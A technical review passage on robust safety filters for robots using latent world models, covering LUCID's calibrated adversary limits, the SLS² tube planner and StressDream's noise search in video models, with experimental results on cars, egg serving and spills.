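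To check whether the encoder is causing the refusals, a practitioner can first look for another filter that uses the same encoder and does better. In Seo and Bajcsy's car under the position push, the filter whose adversary had no out-of-distribution limit flagged 76% of safe states as unsafe. With the limit, it flagged 2.3% and missed 6.6% of the dangers. Both used the same encoder, so lost information cannot explain the 76%. The filters must be compared at the same rate of missed dangers, because a nominal filter may refuse less only by missing more. If every filter on an encoder refuses too much, the encoder may be the cause, but the classifiers may also be poor, as the full-state result in the maze shows.

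Paired scenes give more direct evidence. The practitioner changes one relevant fact, such as whether the bottle is full, keeps everything else the same, and compares the latent states. If the latent states are practically identical, a filter that uses only them cannot respond to that fact. If the difference is missing from the sensor readings, a new encoder will not recover it.

Kim and colleagues test how well an observation distinguishes safe from unsafe states, using only labelled recordings. They train a simple classifier to predict the safety label from the encoded observation and estimate how much of the uncertainty about the label the observation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They applied the test to a robot that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax overheats. Camera images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. This difference was much less visible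 in the classifier's accuracy, which was 87% with the camera alone.

For the rice bottle, however, the camera scored 0.96, because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. The test doesn't measure whether the model can foresee a spill, so Kim and colleagues also compared predictions 16 steps ahead with what happened. When the two rice models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

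Inspecting the imagined failures can mislead, because a false failure doesn't always come from an adversary. In one recording, the camera-only wax model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan off the hotplate would lead to overheating, though no adversary was involved. The filter built on that model lifted the pan in only 3 of 20 trials. Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict infrared as well as camera images, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials while still receiving only camera images. This filter generally lifted the pan earlier than one with infrared input, so it had learned to lift the pan but not exactly when.

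It may be more informative to ask whether the imagined failure could happen in any physical situation that fits the robot's sensor readings so far. A spill could happen if the bottle is full, so the robot needs to find out more about the bottle. Nothing the robot has failed to observe could make an egg leap off a level spatula, so the fault in that case lies in the model or in what the adversary is allowed to do with it.

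## Limiting the adversary to plausible transitions

An extra sensor won't help if an imagined failure couldn't result from anything the robot has failed to observe. The planner must instead restrict which transitions the adversary can choose. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID (Latent-space Uncertainty-Calibrated In-distribution Disturbance), does this with two limits, both set from recorded data.

### Two limits on each prediction

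For a latent state $z$ and an action $a$, the adversary may choose any prediction $f_z^d$ in the set

$$\mathcal{F}(z,a) = \Big\{ f_z^d :\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_z^d(z,a) \,\|\, f_z(z,a)\big) \le \epsilon_{\text{KL}}, \;\; \mathbb{P}_{z' \sim f_z^d}\big(s_{\text{OOD}}(z') > \epsilon_{\text{OOD}}\big) \le \alpha_{\text{OOD}} \Big\}.$$

The KL limit restricts how far the altered prediction can move from the nominal one. The function $s_{\text{OOD}}$ gives higher scores to latent states that look less like the training data. The altered prediction may assign at most a share $\alpha_{\text{OOD}}$ of its probability to states that score above the threshold. The score comes from a flow-matching model. This network learns to turn random noise into latent states like those in the training data, so it can estimate how common a given state is there.

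A useful set must contain what can really happen (coverage) and leave out what can't (precision). The KL limit provides coverage if its radius is large enough to include what the real system does. But a ball that large also contains latent states unlike anything in the recordings, and the model may assign some of them high probability. The OOD limit is meant to remove those states. It would not be enough alone, because many recordings contain a car in the disc, so the adversary could still move a distant car straight there.

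Some false outcomes pass both limits. A 1.5 cm sideways slip under the steering flip has a low OOD score, so only the KL limit can exclude it, and it can do so only if the model predicts sideways position precisely.

The order of the two distributions in LUCID's KL divergence lets the adversary concentrate probability on a single bad outcome. If the model assigns a steering flip a probability of one half, making the flip certain produces a divergence of $\log 2$. With the order reversed, the divergence would be infinite, because the altered prediction assigns zero probability to no flip, which has probability one half under the model. World-model training uses the same order as LUCID when it compares the encoding of a real observation with the prediction.

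### Calibration on whole trajectories

Steps within one recording depend on each other, since a spatula that is oily now will still be oily a moment later. Treating each step as a separate example would violate the assumption behind conformal calibration. Seo and Bajcsy therefore treat each trajectory as one example and score it by its worst step:

$$S(\tau) = \max_{t} s_t, \qquad \epsilon = S_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

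Here $s_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ trajectory scores. If a new trajectory's largest score is below the threshold, all its scores are. A new trajectory of the same length therefore stays within the limit at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The calibration sets the KL radius and the OOD threshold separately, so if each uses error rate $\alpha$, both hold with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

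For the simulated car, Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 held-out trajectories of 100 steps and an error rate of 1% for each limit. Each limit is then the tenth largest of the 1,000 trajectory scores. Nine trajectories exceed it, but each may do so at only one step, so as few as nine of the 100,000 recorded steps may be over the limit. An error rate of 1% per trajectory can thus correspond to about one in 10,000 per step.

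That makes the limit loose at ordinary steps. If the errors followed a bell curve in one dimension, a limit that one step in 100 exceeds would lie at 2.6 standard deviations, which is a KL divergence of 3.3. A limit that one step in 10,000 exceeds would lie at 3.9 standard deviations, which is a KL divergence of 7.6. The limit is even looser when some moments are harder to predict than others. Suppose the score is normally 0.5 while an egg rests on the spatula and 8 when it starts to slide. While the egg rests, a single threshold of 8 lets the adversary deviate sixteen times as much in KL divergence as the real system normally does.

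Weighting the steps can tighten such thresholds. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) scores a trajectory by $\max_t w_t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$. With equal weights, the largest errors, usually those furthest ahead, determine the threshold and make the regions for early steps too large. Fitting the weights on separate calibration data reduces this problem. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) also optimises the score to keep the regions small. Weights that depend only on time would help LUCID less, because an egg can start to slide at any step. LUCID would need weights that depend on the situation.

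### What 50 trajectories can support

The rank $k$ can't exceed the number of calibration trajectories, $n$, so the error rate can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. Seo and Bajcsy used 50 trajectories for the real egg, which makes the minimum 1/51, or about 2%. With the 200 trajectories in the block simulation, the minimum is about 0.5%.

At the minimum error rate of 2%, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration data, so one odd recording can set the limit for every situation the robot meets. The true coverage averages 98%, but it falls below 94% for one calibration set in 20, assuming independent trajectories. An error rate of 10% would use the fifth largest score, and the standard deviation in coverage would be about four percentage points. Seo and Bajcsy don't state which error rate they chose for the egg.

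Calibration of the OOD limit uses only real states, because nobody has a representative sample of the states that an adversary might invent. It therefore guarantees only how often the limit accepts real states. A score that assigned every state the same value would meet this guarantee and exclude nothing. The limit's ability to reject impossible states depends entirely on the learned score, so calibrating on more data would not make the limit reject them.

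### Training the adversary

Searching over every permitted distribution is impractical in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, so Seo and Bajcsy train a small network that takes the model's prediction and outputs a change to it. The car's model predicts a bell curve for each of 32 random coordinates, alongside 512 features that summarise the past. The network can shift each mean by up to 1 and each standard deviation by up to 0.5, but it does not change the 512 features of the current prediction. Its output starts at zero, so training begins from the nominal prediction.

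Those caps do little to keep the adversary plausible. The model's standard deviations can be as small as 0.1, so a shift of 1 can be ten standard deviations, with a KL divergence of 50 from one coordinate. The real restraint comes from penalties in the network's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \mathbb{E}\Big[ Q(z', a') + \lambda_{\text{OOD}}\big[s_{\text{OOD}}(z') - \epsilon_{\text{OOD}}\big]_+ + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(f_z^d \,\|\, f_z) - \epsilon_{\text{KL}}\big]_+ \Big].$$

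Here $Q$ is the critic, a network that estimates the safety value of taking action $a'$ in state $z'$, and $[x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$. This hinge penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it.

A hinge penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. Suppose exceeding the KL limit by 0.2 lowers the safety value by 0.5. With a coefficient $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ of 1, the penalty is 0.2 and the loss still falls by 0.3, so training favours the violation. With a coefficient of 10, the penalty is 2 and the loss rises by 1.5, so training discourages it. The OOD penalty also differs slightly from the definition of the set, which allows a small share of unfamiliar states. In training, every sampled state above the threshold adds to the loss.

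The critic, the adversary and the fallback policy learn together, while the world model and the OOD score stay fixed:

1. The program encodes a recorded observation and imagines a rollout from it. The policy picks each action, and the altered prediction supplies the next state. Rollouts last up to 50 steps for the car and the blocks and up to 30 for the egg, but they stop early if a state's OOD score exceeds the threshold.
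2. The program draws stored steps from these rollouts, samples new outcomes using the current adversary, and moves the critic's estimates towards the values that the robust recursion gives.
3. At every second critic update, it uses gradients to adjust the adversary so that $\mathcal{L}_d$ falls.
4. At every fourth critic update for the car and the egg, and every eighth for the blocks, it adjusts the policy to raise the critic's value.

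The adversary gets more updates than the policy so that it stays close to the worst-case response to the current policy. If the policy changed faster, it could learn to beat an outdated adversary.

The method also discourages the robot from exploiting the model's errors. Following the earlier filter of Seo and colleagues, it lowers the failure margin for state-action pairs that the training data cover poorly. LUCID penalises the policy for choosing unfamiliar actions and the adversary for producing unfamiliar results. After training, the safety filter no longer needs to search, because the critic gives the value of each proposed action directly. Sample-and-verify still runs the adversary network to simulate each candidate's outcome.

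### The car with different limits

On the simulated car, Seo and Bajcsy tested what each limit contributes by retraining the filter with one limit removed or changed and comparing each version with the exact solution on the grid.

| Limits on the adversary | False alarms, steering flip | Missed dangers, steering flip | False alarms, position push | Missed dangers, position push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
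| Both limits, as calibrated (LUCID) | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| No OOD limit | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Half the KL radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Double the KL radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Euclidean distance instead of KL | 79.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

For bell curves of fixed width, doubling the KL radius extends the adversary's reach by only 41%, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance between their centers. Under the position push, this raised false alarms from 2.3% to 73.3%, even with the OOD limit in place. Halving the radius shortens the reach by 29%, and missed dangers rose from 6.6% to 27.1%. A filter this sensitive works well only if the radius is nearly right, and an OOD limit can't make up for a radius that is too large.

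Calibrating on the largest score in each trajectory seems to have worked well here, even though it allows a looser limit. In the bell-curve example, a limit set step by step would be less than half the trajectory limit, and halving the car's limit caused many more missed dangers. The ablation doesn't show that 1% was the best error rate, because Seo and Bajcsy did not try others.

Euclidean distance failed in opposite ways under the two disturbances, although its threshold was also calibrated. It treats a shift of 1 the same in every latent coordinate, whether the model's standard deviation is 0.1 or 1. The KL divergence for that shift is 50 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.5 when it is 1. Under the steering flip, the Euclidean threshold probably had to be large enough to cover a reversed turn, which also allowed the adversary to make equally large shifts in directions the car can't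 move.

LUCID's advantage over plain sampling depended on the disturbance. Under the steering flip, LUCID had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 95.8%, and the filter that keeps the worst of ten samples scored 95.9%. That disturbance has only two outcomes per action, so ten samples will usually include both. Under the position push, which can shift the car by any amount in two directions, LUCID scored 95.6% and the sampling filter 91.1%.

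Seo and Bajcsy also tested the filters in driving by letting each one intervene in 1,000 random action sequences, half of which would lead to a crash under the worst disturbance.

| Filter | Crashes, steering flip | Crashes, position push |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten samples | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 3.8% | 2.1% |

LUCID had fewer crashes than the sampling filter, although it missed more dangers on the grid under both disturbances. Its fallback actions must have been better, since avoiding a crash requires steering out of danger as well as detecting it.

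### An adversary that helps the robot

An adversary that was too weak would also raise few false alarms. Seo and Bajcsy's test with a reversed adversary, which looked for the safest outcome within the same limits, helps rule this out. The correct answer in that test is the exact solution for a car with reliable steering, although the world model was trained only on cars with unreliable steering.

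The nominal filter wrongly flagged 12.2% of the states that are safe for a car with reliable steering. LUCID's reversed version wrongly flagged 0.9%, so its limits still allowed the good outcomes that are lost in the average. The reversed version missed 5.9% of the dangers, while the nominal filter missed 3.1%. Doubling the KL radius raised missed dangers to 10.9%, and using Euclidean distance raised them to 11.3%. Removing the OOD limit did more harm than either change.

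The changes that made the pessimistic filter predict false dangers under the steering flip thus made the optimistic one predict false escapes. Sampling again did well in this test, matching LUCID's balanced accuracy of 96.6%.

### Serving real eggs

For the egg task, Seo and Bajcsy collected 900 runs in which a person operated the arm, and labelled every frame for falls and flips. They varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with Scotch tape or heavy-duty tape. The robot received two camera images and its own joint positions, but no measurement of friction.

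In the first test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings on all three surfaces, for a total of 150 replays per filter. LUCID had fewer failures on every surface than the nominal filter, which prevented failures on only some of them. They report that the overall failure rate fell from 44% to 13%, presumably across these replays, since neither percentage could come from 20 trials. Most of the recordings had originally ended in failure, so these rates do not describe ordinary serving.

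The next test is more relevant to over-pessimism because it measured task success. A diffusion policy and π0.5 each tried to serve eggs 20 times under each filter, with Scotch tape on the spatula. LUCID raised both policies' success rates more than the nominal filter did, so its caution did not simply stop the arm from serving.

In the sample-and-verify test, again with 20 trials per method, success rose from 35% (7 eggs) to 70% (14 eggs). Choosing by nominal predictions did no better than the policy alone. The result is promising but uncertain because there were so few trials. If the true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 6% of such comparisons.

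The hardware tests of the filter compared LUCID only with nominal predictions, so they show that pessimism helped, but not that the OOD limit kept it from becoming excessive. The evidence for that comes from the car results and from the block simulation, in which the robot almost never completed the task without the limit.

### When the calibration no longer applies

Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their soft penalties may let implausible states through, particularly when the world model is inaccurate. The coverage guarantee also weakens as the adversary steers rollouts away from the calibration data.

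The guarantee covers predictions that start from real observations. In an imagined rollout, only the first prediction does. The second starts from a state the adversary has altered, and if that state is false, the next uncertainty set surrounds a prediction about a situation that never arises. The rollout can continue this way for up to 50 steps. Stopping it when the OOD score gets too high helps only if the false state scores high enough to trigger the stop.

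The robot's own behaviour can also shift the distribution. A person operated the arm in the egg recordings, but a task policy and a fallback choose the actions when the robot is deployed. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, kept a world model and the true dynamics fixed and changed only the policy. Under the strongest shift they tested, prediction sets that should have covered 90% of outcomes covered 55.0%.

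They restored the coverage by reweighting the calibration examples. The weight is the ratio of how often each state and action occurs under the new policy to how often it occurred under the old one:

$$w(z,a) = \frac{q(z,a)}{p(z,a)}.$$

Coverage was 91.0% with exact weights and 90.9% with learned weights. Reweighting can't help where the old policy never went, because there are no examples to weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, which is where latent world models operate.

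*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a circular problem with recalibrating after each policy change. New data give a new error bound, the new bound changes how the robot acts, and the changed actions produce different errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles this by adding an offset to the threshold, large enough to cover the shift that the next policy update can cause. The offset restores the guarantee but enlarges the set, which adds caution, some of which may be unnecessary.

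### Choosing a size by what it costs

LUCID's calibration starts from an error rate, which determines the set size. That choice doesn't depend on the task, so the calibration doesn't show whether a slightly smaller set would let the robot finish far more often. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, reverse the procedure and estimate two quantities for each of a range of set sizes. Miscoverage is the chance that the true outcome falls outside the set. Regret is how much worse the robust decision turns out than the best decision in hindsight.

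For a loss that lies between 0 and $B$, with average $\bar{\ell}$ over $n$ calibration examples, their estimate is

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar{\ell} + \frac{B}{n+1}.$$

The second term adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss. This makes the estimate, on average over calibration sets, at least as high as the expected loss on a new example. If 2 of 50 trajectories leave the set, the estimated miscoverage is 3/51, or 5.9%. If none do, it is 1/51, the same 2% minimum as before. If the regret is time lost, with a maximum of 60 seconds and an average of 6 seconds across the 50 trajectories, the estimate is 7.1 seconds.

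Plotting the estimated miscoverage and regret for every size shows how much regret each increase in protection adds. But picking a size after looking at the plot biases the estimates, because a size may look good by luck. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the data, choosing the size on one half and estimating both quantities again on the other. With 50 trajectories, this leaves 25 for the final estimate and raises the minimum miscoverage to 3.8%.

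In tests on a linear programme, a stock-ordering problem, a portfolio and a shortest-path problem, three conventional rules that aim for 95% coverage achieved low miscoverage but high regret. The set sizes chosen from the estimated curves came close to the best trade-off for the specified preferences. Setting coverage at 95% or 99% out of habit can therefore lead to high regret even when the set contains only plausible outcomes.

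Applying this to a robot would take much more work. In Zhou and Zhu's problems, the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. Demand for a product is the same however much a shop orders, so one record of demand is enough to score every possible order. But whether an egg flips depends on how the robot tilts the spatula, and a recording of one tilt doesn't show the result of another. Testing ten set sizes directly would mean training ten filters and running each one many times.

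The theory also assumes that a smaller set never raises the expected cost. This assumption fails for a robot when the smaller set omits real dangers and more eggs end up on the table as a result. The estimates remain valid without the assumption, but some set sizes may then be worse than others on both measures, and the method discards them.

### Bounding every possible error

An alternative to training an adversary is to compute a region that contains every outcome the calibrated errors could produce. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this for a planner that they call SLS². Their world model predicts a single next state instead of a distribution, and they surround it with an ellipsoid of possible errors $e$:

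$$\mathcal{E}(s,u) = \big\{ e : e^{\top}\, \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e \le q \big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the latent state, $u$ is the action, and the matrix $\Sigma$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. Calibration then sets its size through $q$. If $\Sigma$ varies with the state and action, the set can be small while an egg rests and large when it starts to slide. A single KL radius can't do this unless the model's own predicted spread is accurate. Nath and colleagues used a variable shape for only one of their three constrained tasks, a two-joint arm, and a fixed shape for the other two.

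To cover a plan of $T$ steps with total error rate $\delta$, they calibrate each step at $\delta/T$ and add up the chances of error. A 10% total rate over ten steps requires 1% per step. This rule ignores any clustering of errors, so it can be more cautious than LUCID's trajectory score when errors do cluster. Calibrating per step lets them use tens of thousands of individual transitions, but each new error must be exchangeable with the recorded ones. That may not hold, because the recordings came from the expert runs that supplied the training data, and a planner may not act like the expert.

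The planner then chooses a path together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. It linearises the model around the path to calculate how far each error can still push the state at every later step. Adding these effects gives a tube around the path, and the whole tube must satisfy the safety constraint. Feedback keeps the tube from growing without bound. If it halves every past deviation at each step, ten errors of size 1 add up to just under 2 instead of 10.

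In one simulated test, an arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm. SLS² reached the goal safely in 94% of runs, compared with 28% for a version with the constraints but no tube. In another, two arms had to carry a rope past an obstacle. SLS² succeeded safely in 89% of runs and never hit the obstacle. A planner with no constraints reached the goal in every run but was safe in only 54%. Compared with that planner, SLS² completed slightly fewer runs but had many more safe ones.

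The formal guarantee for the rope is much weaker than this result. Nath and colleagues used an error rate of 40%, so the guarantee would be only a 60% chance of staying inside the tube over one planning horizon. They tested the robust planner only in simulation, where it took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step. LUCID does its search during training, so it has much less to compute while the robot moves.

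SLS² also requires the entire tube to stay within a region of familiar latent states. This makes the planner more cautious, because an action that might lead to an unfamiliar result breaks a constraint. LUCID's OOD limit is similar but makes the planner less cautious, since it stops the adversary from using unfamiliar results and so removes reasons to reject an action. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) also limits the planner, using a novelty detector to keep proposed action sequences close to the training data.

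A limit on the planner can't correct an adversary that invents unfamiliar failures for ordinary actions, and would make that problem worse.

The two methods also need different world models. SLS² ran on latent states of 10 to 24 numbers, and it can use a model that predicts a single outcome because it learns the model's errors separately. LUCID handles 544 numbers for the egg, but it needs a model that provides an explicit probability distribution for it to alter, so it doesn't apply directly to video models that generate the future by gradually removing noise.

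## Steering video models towards failures that could happen

A video diffusion model predicts no bell curve for an adversary to shift. It starts from a large array of random numbers and removes noise from it step by step until a video of the future is left. The recent camera images $o^{\text{hist}}$ and the planned actions $a$ guide each step. The sampler adds no randomness along the way, so these inputs and the initial noise $\epsilon$ completely determine the video:

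$$o = f_\theta(\epsilon, o^{\text{hist}}, a).$$

A video model can show coffee beans staying in their bag with one draw of noise and spilling with another. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and has an adversary search for noise that makes the model generate a failure. It penalises noise that does not look like a random draw.

StressDream applies its method to two large video models, Vista and Ctrl-World, which generate clips from random numbers, or noise. Vista uses 921,600 numbers to generate 2.5 seconds of driving video. Ctrl-World uses 57,600 to generate one second of video of a robot arm from three cameras. All the frames in a clip come from the same noise, so the adversary cannot make a block slippery in one frame and sticky in the next unless the model can generate such a clip. For longer futures, Ctrl-World starts each new clip from the last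 frame of the previous one. StressDream picks the noise for each clip in turn, so the adversary gets a new choice every second.

### Scoring a video with a question

LUCID's adversary lowers a safety value that a network has learned for one task. StressDream instead puts a question about the failure to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images and video. For the coffee bag, the question is "Is the coffee bean spilled?" The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

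$$C^{\text{sem}}(o) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid o) - \log p(\text{no} \mid o).$$

Even odds give a score of 0, and a 90% chance of "yes" gives about 2.2. The score changes smoothly with the video, so a program can calculate which small changes to the video would raise the score, even while the answer is still "no". If a question describes success, such as whether two blocks are stacked, the search raises the probability of "no" instead.

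The scorer has to suit the scene. For the robot arm, the vision-language model was much worse at detecting failures from one camera than from all three. For driving, an off-the-shelf model was unreliable at judging how scenes change over time, so Seo and colleagues used a version trained on driving videos. They also used X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a description of the event and descriptions of its absence.

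To improve the noise, the program needs the gradient of the score with respect to $\epsilon$. The exact gradient runs back through all 50 denoising steps $d^{\tau}$, and StressDream replaces it with a shortcut:

$$\nabla_{\epsilon} C = \Big[\prod_{\tau} \frac{\partial d^{\tau}}{\partial x^{\tau}}\Big]^{\top} \nabla_{o}\, C \;\approx\; \beta\, \nabla_{o}\, C.$$

The shortcut replaces the whole product of derivatives with a single number, $\beta$, so the program has to differentiate only the scorer. The shortcut would be exact if changing one number in the noise changed only the corresponding number in the generated clip, always by the same factor.

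On Vista, the exact gradient was impractical even on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, while the shortcut raised the score steadily. On Ctrl-World, where both were possible, only the shortcut raised the score. Seo and colleagues suspect that the exact gradient faded or lost numerical precision over 50 steps. A poor gradient can make the search miss a failure, but it does not directly alter the video, because the unmodified model generates a complete clip from the current noise at each search step. StressDream keeps the clip with the highest score.

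### Why random noise has a length of 240

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) describes how a search over noise can raise a score by leaving the region that the model was trained on. It proposes keeping the noise where random draws usually fall, which is not where the probability density is highest.

The squared length of a noise vector is the sum of $D$ squared random numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so

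$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon\|^2 = D, \qquad \text{sd}\big(\|\epsilon\|^2\big) = \sqrt{2D}.$$

For Ctrl-World, $D$ is 57,600, so the squared length is 57,600 give or take 339, and the length is 240 give or take 0.7. More than 99.99% of draws have a length between 237 and 243. For Vista, the typical length is 960, with the same spread of 0.7.

The density is proportional to $e^{-\|\epsilon\|^2/2}$ and peaks at the zero vector, where it is $e^{28{,}800}$ times as high as at a length of 240. Yet a random draw almost never lands near zero, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the length from 240 to 120 raises the density by a factor of $e^{21{,}600}$, but a ball of half the radius has only $2^{-57{,}600}$ of the volume, or about $e^{-39{,}900}$, which far outweighs the gain in density.

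Nearly all noise draws land in a region called the typical set. A denoiser learns from noise in this region, so its output is unreliable for noise outside it. Seo and colleagues show that noise with a high density but an atypical length can produce blurred people, or people who turn into vehicles. An adversary that only had to keep the density high could move the noise towards zero and produce such videos.

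### Three tests of randomness

StressDream adds a plausibility term to the score, with one penalty for each of three properties of random noise:

$$C^{\text{pla}}(\epsilon) = -\lambda_1\big(\|\epsilon\| - \sqrt{D}\big)^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{k}\,\big\|\hat{\Sigma} - I\big\|_F^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda_3}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat{p}_b - \bar{p}\big)^2.$$

The first penalty keeps the vector's length near $\sqrt{D}$. Length alone is a weak test, since a vector of 57,600 ones has a length of exactly $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$ but is a uniform block of colour.

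The second penalty tests isotropy, meaning that the numbers vary equally and independently. The program shuffles the numbers, cuts them into blocks of $k$, and computes $\hat{\Sigma}$, the matrix of average products for each pair of positions within a block. For random noise, this matrix is close to the identity matrix $I$. With 240 blocks of 240 numbers, the setting for Ctrl-World, $\|\hat{\Sigma}-I\|_F^2/k$ averages about 1 for random noise and is 239 for the vector of ones.

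Because the numbers are shuffled, the isotropy penalty can't detect where they sit in the image. Sorting a real noise sample from its lowest value on the left to its highest on the right would produce a smooth gradient of brightness, but its length would be unchanged, and after shuffling it would be indistinguishable from the original. The third penalty detects the gradient by splitting the noise into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to fine grain, grouping them into $B$ bins and computing the average power $\hat{p}_b$ in each. Random noise has nearly equal power in every bin, while the sorted noise has most of its power in the bins for broad patches.

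An array in which every number is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ would still pass all three tests, though a bell curve never produces one. *NoiseTilt* (2026) argues more generally that penalties of this kind, including StressDream's, are soft constraints and can't guarantee the properties they encourage. It also describes an alternative that projects the search direction onto a set with exactly the required power in each block of frequencies, but finds that this distorts noise that was already acceptable. StressDream does have one hard constraint, which rescales the noise to a length of exactly $\sqrt{D}$ if its length differs from that by more than 3.

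Noise that looks random can also produce an outcome that is extremely improbable under the model. StressDream limits each update to a length of 1, so ten updates on Ctrl-World move the noise by at most about 10. This is small compared with the typical distance of 339 between two independent draws, so Seo and colleagues describe the search as local. But along any single direction chosen beforehand, random draws have a standard deviation of only 1. If all ten updates pointed the same way, the noise would end up about ten standard deviations out in that direction, much further than random sampling would get in practice, while its length would grow by only about 0.2. Real updates change direction, so they move the noise less far, but even in the extreme case the penalties would barely increase if the direction was spread evenly over the frequencies.

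*ORIGEN* (2025), a paper on controlling how objects are oriented in generated images, finds a related weakness in a search with only a length penalty. The search moves toward high scores instead of sampling outcomes in proportion to their probability, so it can overshoot or get stuck at a point where the score is not very high.

### The car with unreliable steering

Seo and colleagues tested the plausibility terms on the car with steering flips, using a small video model that predicts one step at a time from 1,024 random numbers. The adversary used the exact gradient to lower a learned safety score instead of querying a vision-language model. The paper gives a flip probability of 0.2 per step, but the project page, *Naughty Dubins Car*, gives 0.4.

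The test used 5,000 random starting positions, each with a fixed sequence of actions. Seo and colleagues ran each sequence 10,000 times with the true dynamics and labelled it dangerous if any run entered the disc. This standard is more realistic than the exact solution in the LUCID tests, because a crash that requires ten flips in a row would almost never occur in 10,000 runs.

StressDream flagged 88.8% of the 2,147 dangerous sequences, missing about 240, and passed 92.8% of the 2,853 safe ones, raising about 205 false alarms. Because the adversary chooses new noise at every step, some of those false alarms may involve flips that are each possible but very unlikely in combination.

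Without the plausibility terms, the search found slightly more dangers, but its true-negative rate, the share of safe sequences it passed, fell sharply. The imagined cars reached lower safety scores than the real car can under any sequence of flips. Random sampling raised few false alarms but missed many dangers, even with ten samples.

The next table shows what each term contributed. The OOD score, from the same kind of network as LUCID's, served only to check the results. Classifier guidance, the method in the last row, pushes the image towards failure during each denoising step instead of changing the initial noise.

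| Method | Log-probability of the noise length | Isotropy penalty | Spectrum penalty | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 167.1 |
| StressDream | −6.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 171.7 |
| Without the length term | −31.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 206.1 |
| Without the isotropy term | −5.6 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 187.3 |
| Without the spectrum term | −6.3 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 172.2 |
| Without any of the terms | −717.6 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 696.6 |
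| Classifier guidance | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 194.5 |

Removing all three terms quadrupled the OOD score, but removing any one of them raised it by at most 20%, so the terms are partly redundant. The spectrum term made almost no difference to the car's OOD score, though it may matter more for large videos, which can contain far more spatial patterns. StressDream's noise had a flatter spectrum than real random noise because the penalty favors a perfectly flat spectrum, while the spectrum of a random draw is slightly uneven.

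Classifier guidance produced many false alarms even though its OOD score rose only to 194.5. A modest OOD score is therefore weak evidence that a rollout is possible, because each image can look familiar even if the car could not have reached the place it shows.

### Spilled beans and toppled bowls

For the robot arm, Seo and colleagues chose six tasks that can easily go wrong, such as putting a knife in a light bowl that may tip over, or moving an open coffee bag with an unknown amount of beans inside. They trained Ctrl-World further on 100 to 250 human-operated runs per task, including failures. For 100 other runs that had ended in failure, they gave the model only the first images and the actions, and judged by eye whether the imagined video showed a failure. The imagined videos reproduced a larger share of these failures (higher recall) with StressDream than with random sampling, which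 often produced overly optimistic videos.

A method that imagined failure for every run would have 100% recall, so its results on successful runs also matter. StressDream imagined failures for some, but not all, successful runs. Seo and colleagues plot the share for each task but do not treat it as a false alarm rate, because a run may have succeeded by luck. For example, a tilt that spilled nothing from a half-empty coffee bag could have spilled beans from a full one, and the camera images don't show how full the bag is. Many of the successful runs for which StressDream imagined failures looked risky to the researchers.

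Their reasoning is sound, but how many of the alarms were really false remains unknown. Repeating the flagged runs would help settle this. An action sequence with a 30% chance of failure would fail at least once in ten repetitions 97% of the time. If most of the flagged runs succeeded all ten times, with the bag filled differently each time, over-pessimism would be the more likely explanation.

The driving tests provide even less evidence about false alarms, because they used only scenes in which the target event actually followed. In 100 scenes the event was something like a pedestrian crossing or a car merging, and in 200 it was an imminent collision. StressDream's videos matched the described events better than the best of an equal number of random samples. On five rare events, 20 steps of the search also beat the best of 40 random samples.

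Removing the plausibility terms lowered both the match with the described event and the video quality, as measured by an evaluation model not used in the search. Leaving the typical set therefore made the adversary less effective at producing the event. With the terms in place, quality still declined a little in the later steps, so a longer search can degrade the video even when the noise passes the tests.

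### Steering towards events the model does not support

Seo and colleagues also tried to make StressDream generate implausible failures. When they steered it towards a spill, beans spilled from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one, and sticky sweets stayed in their bag even though it was open.

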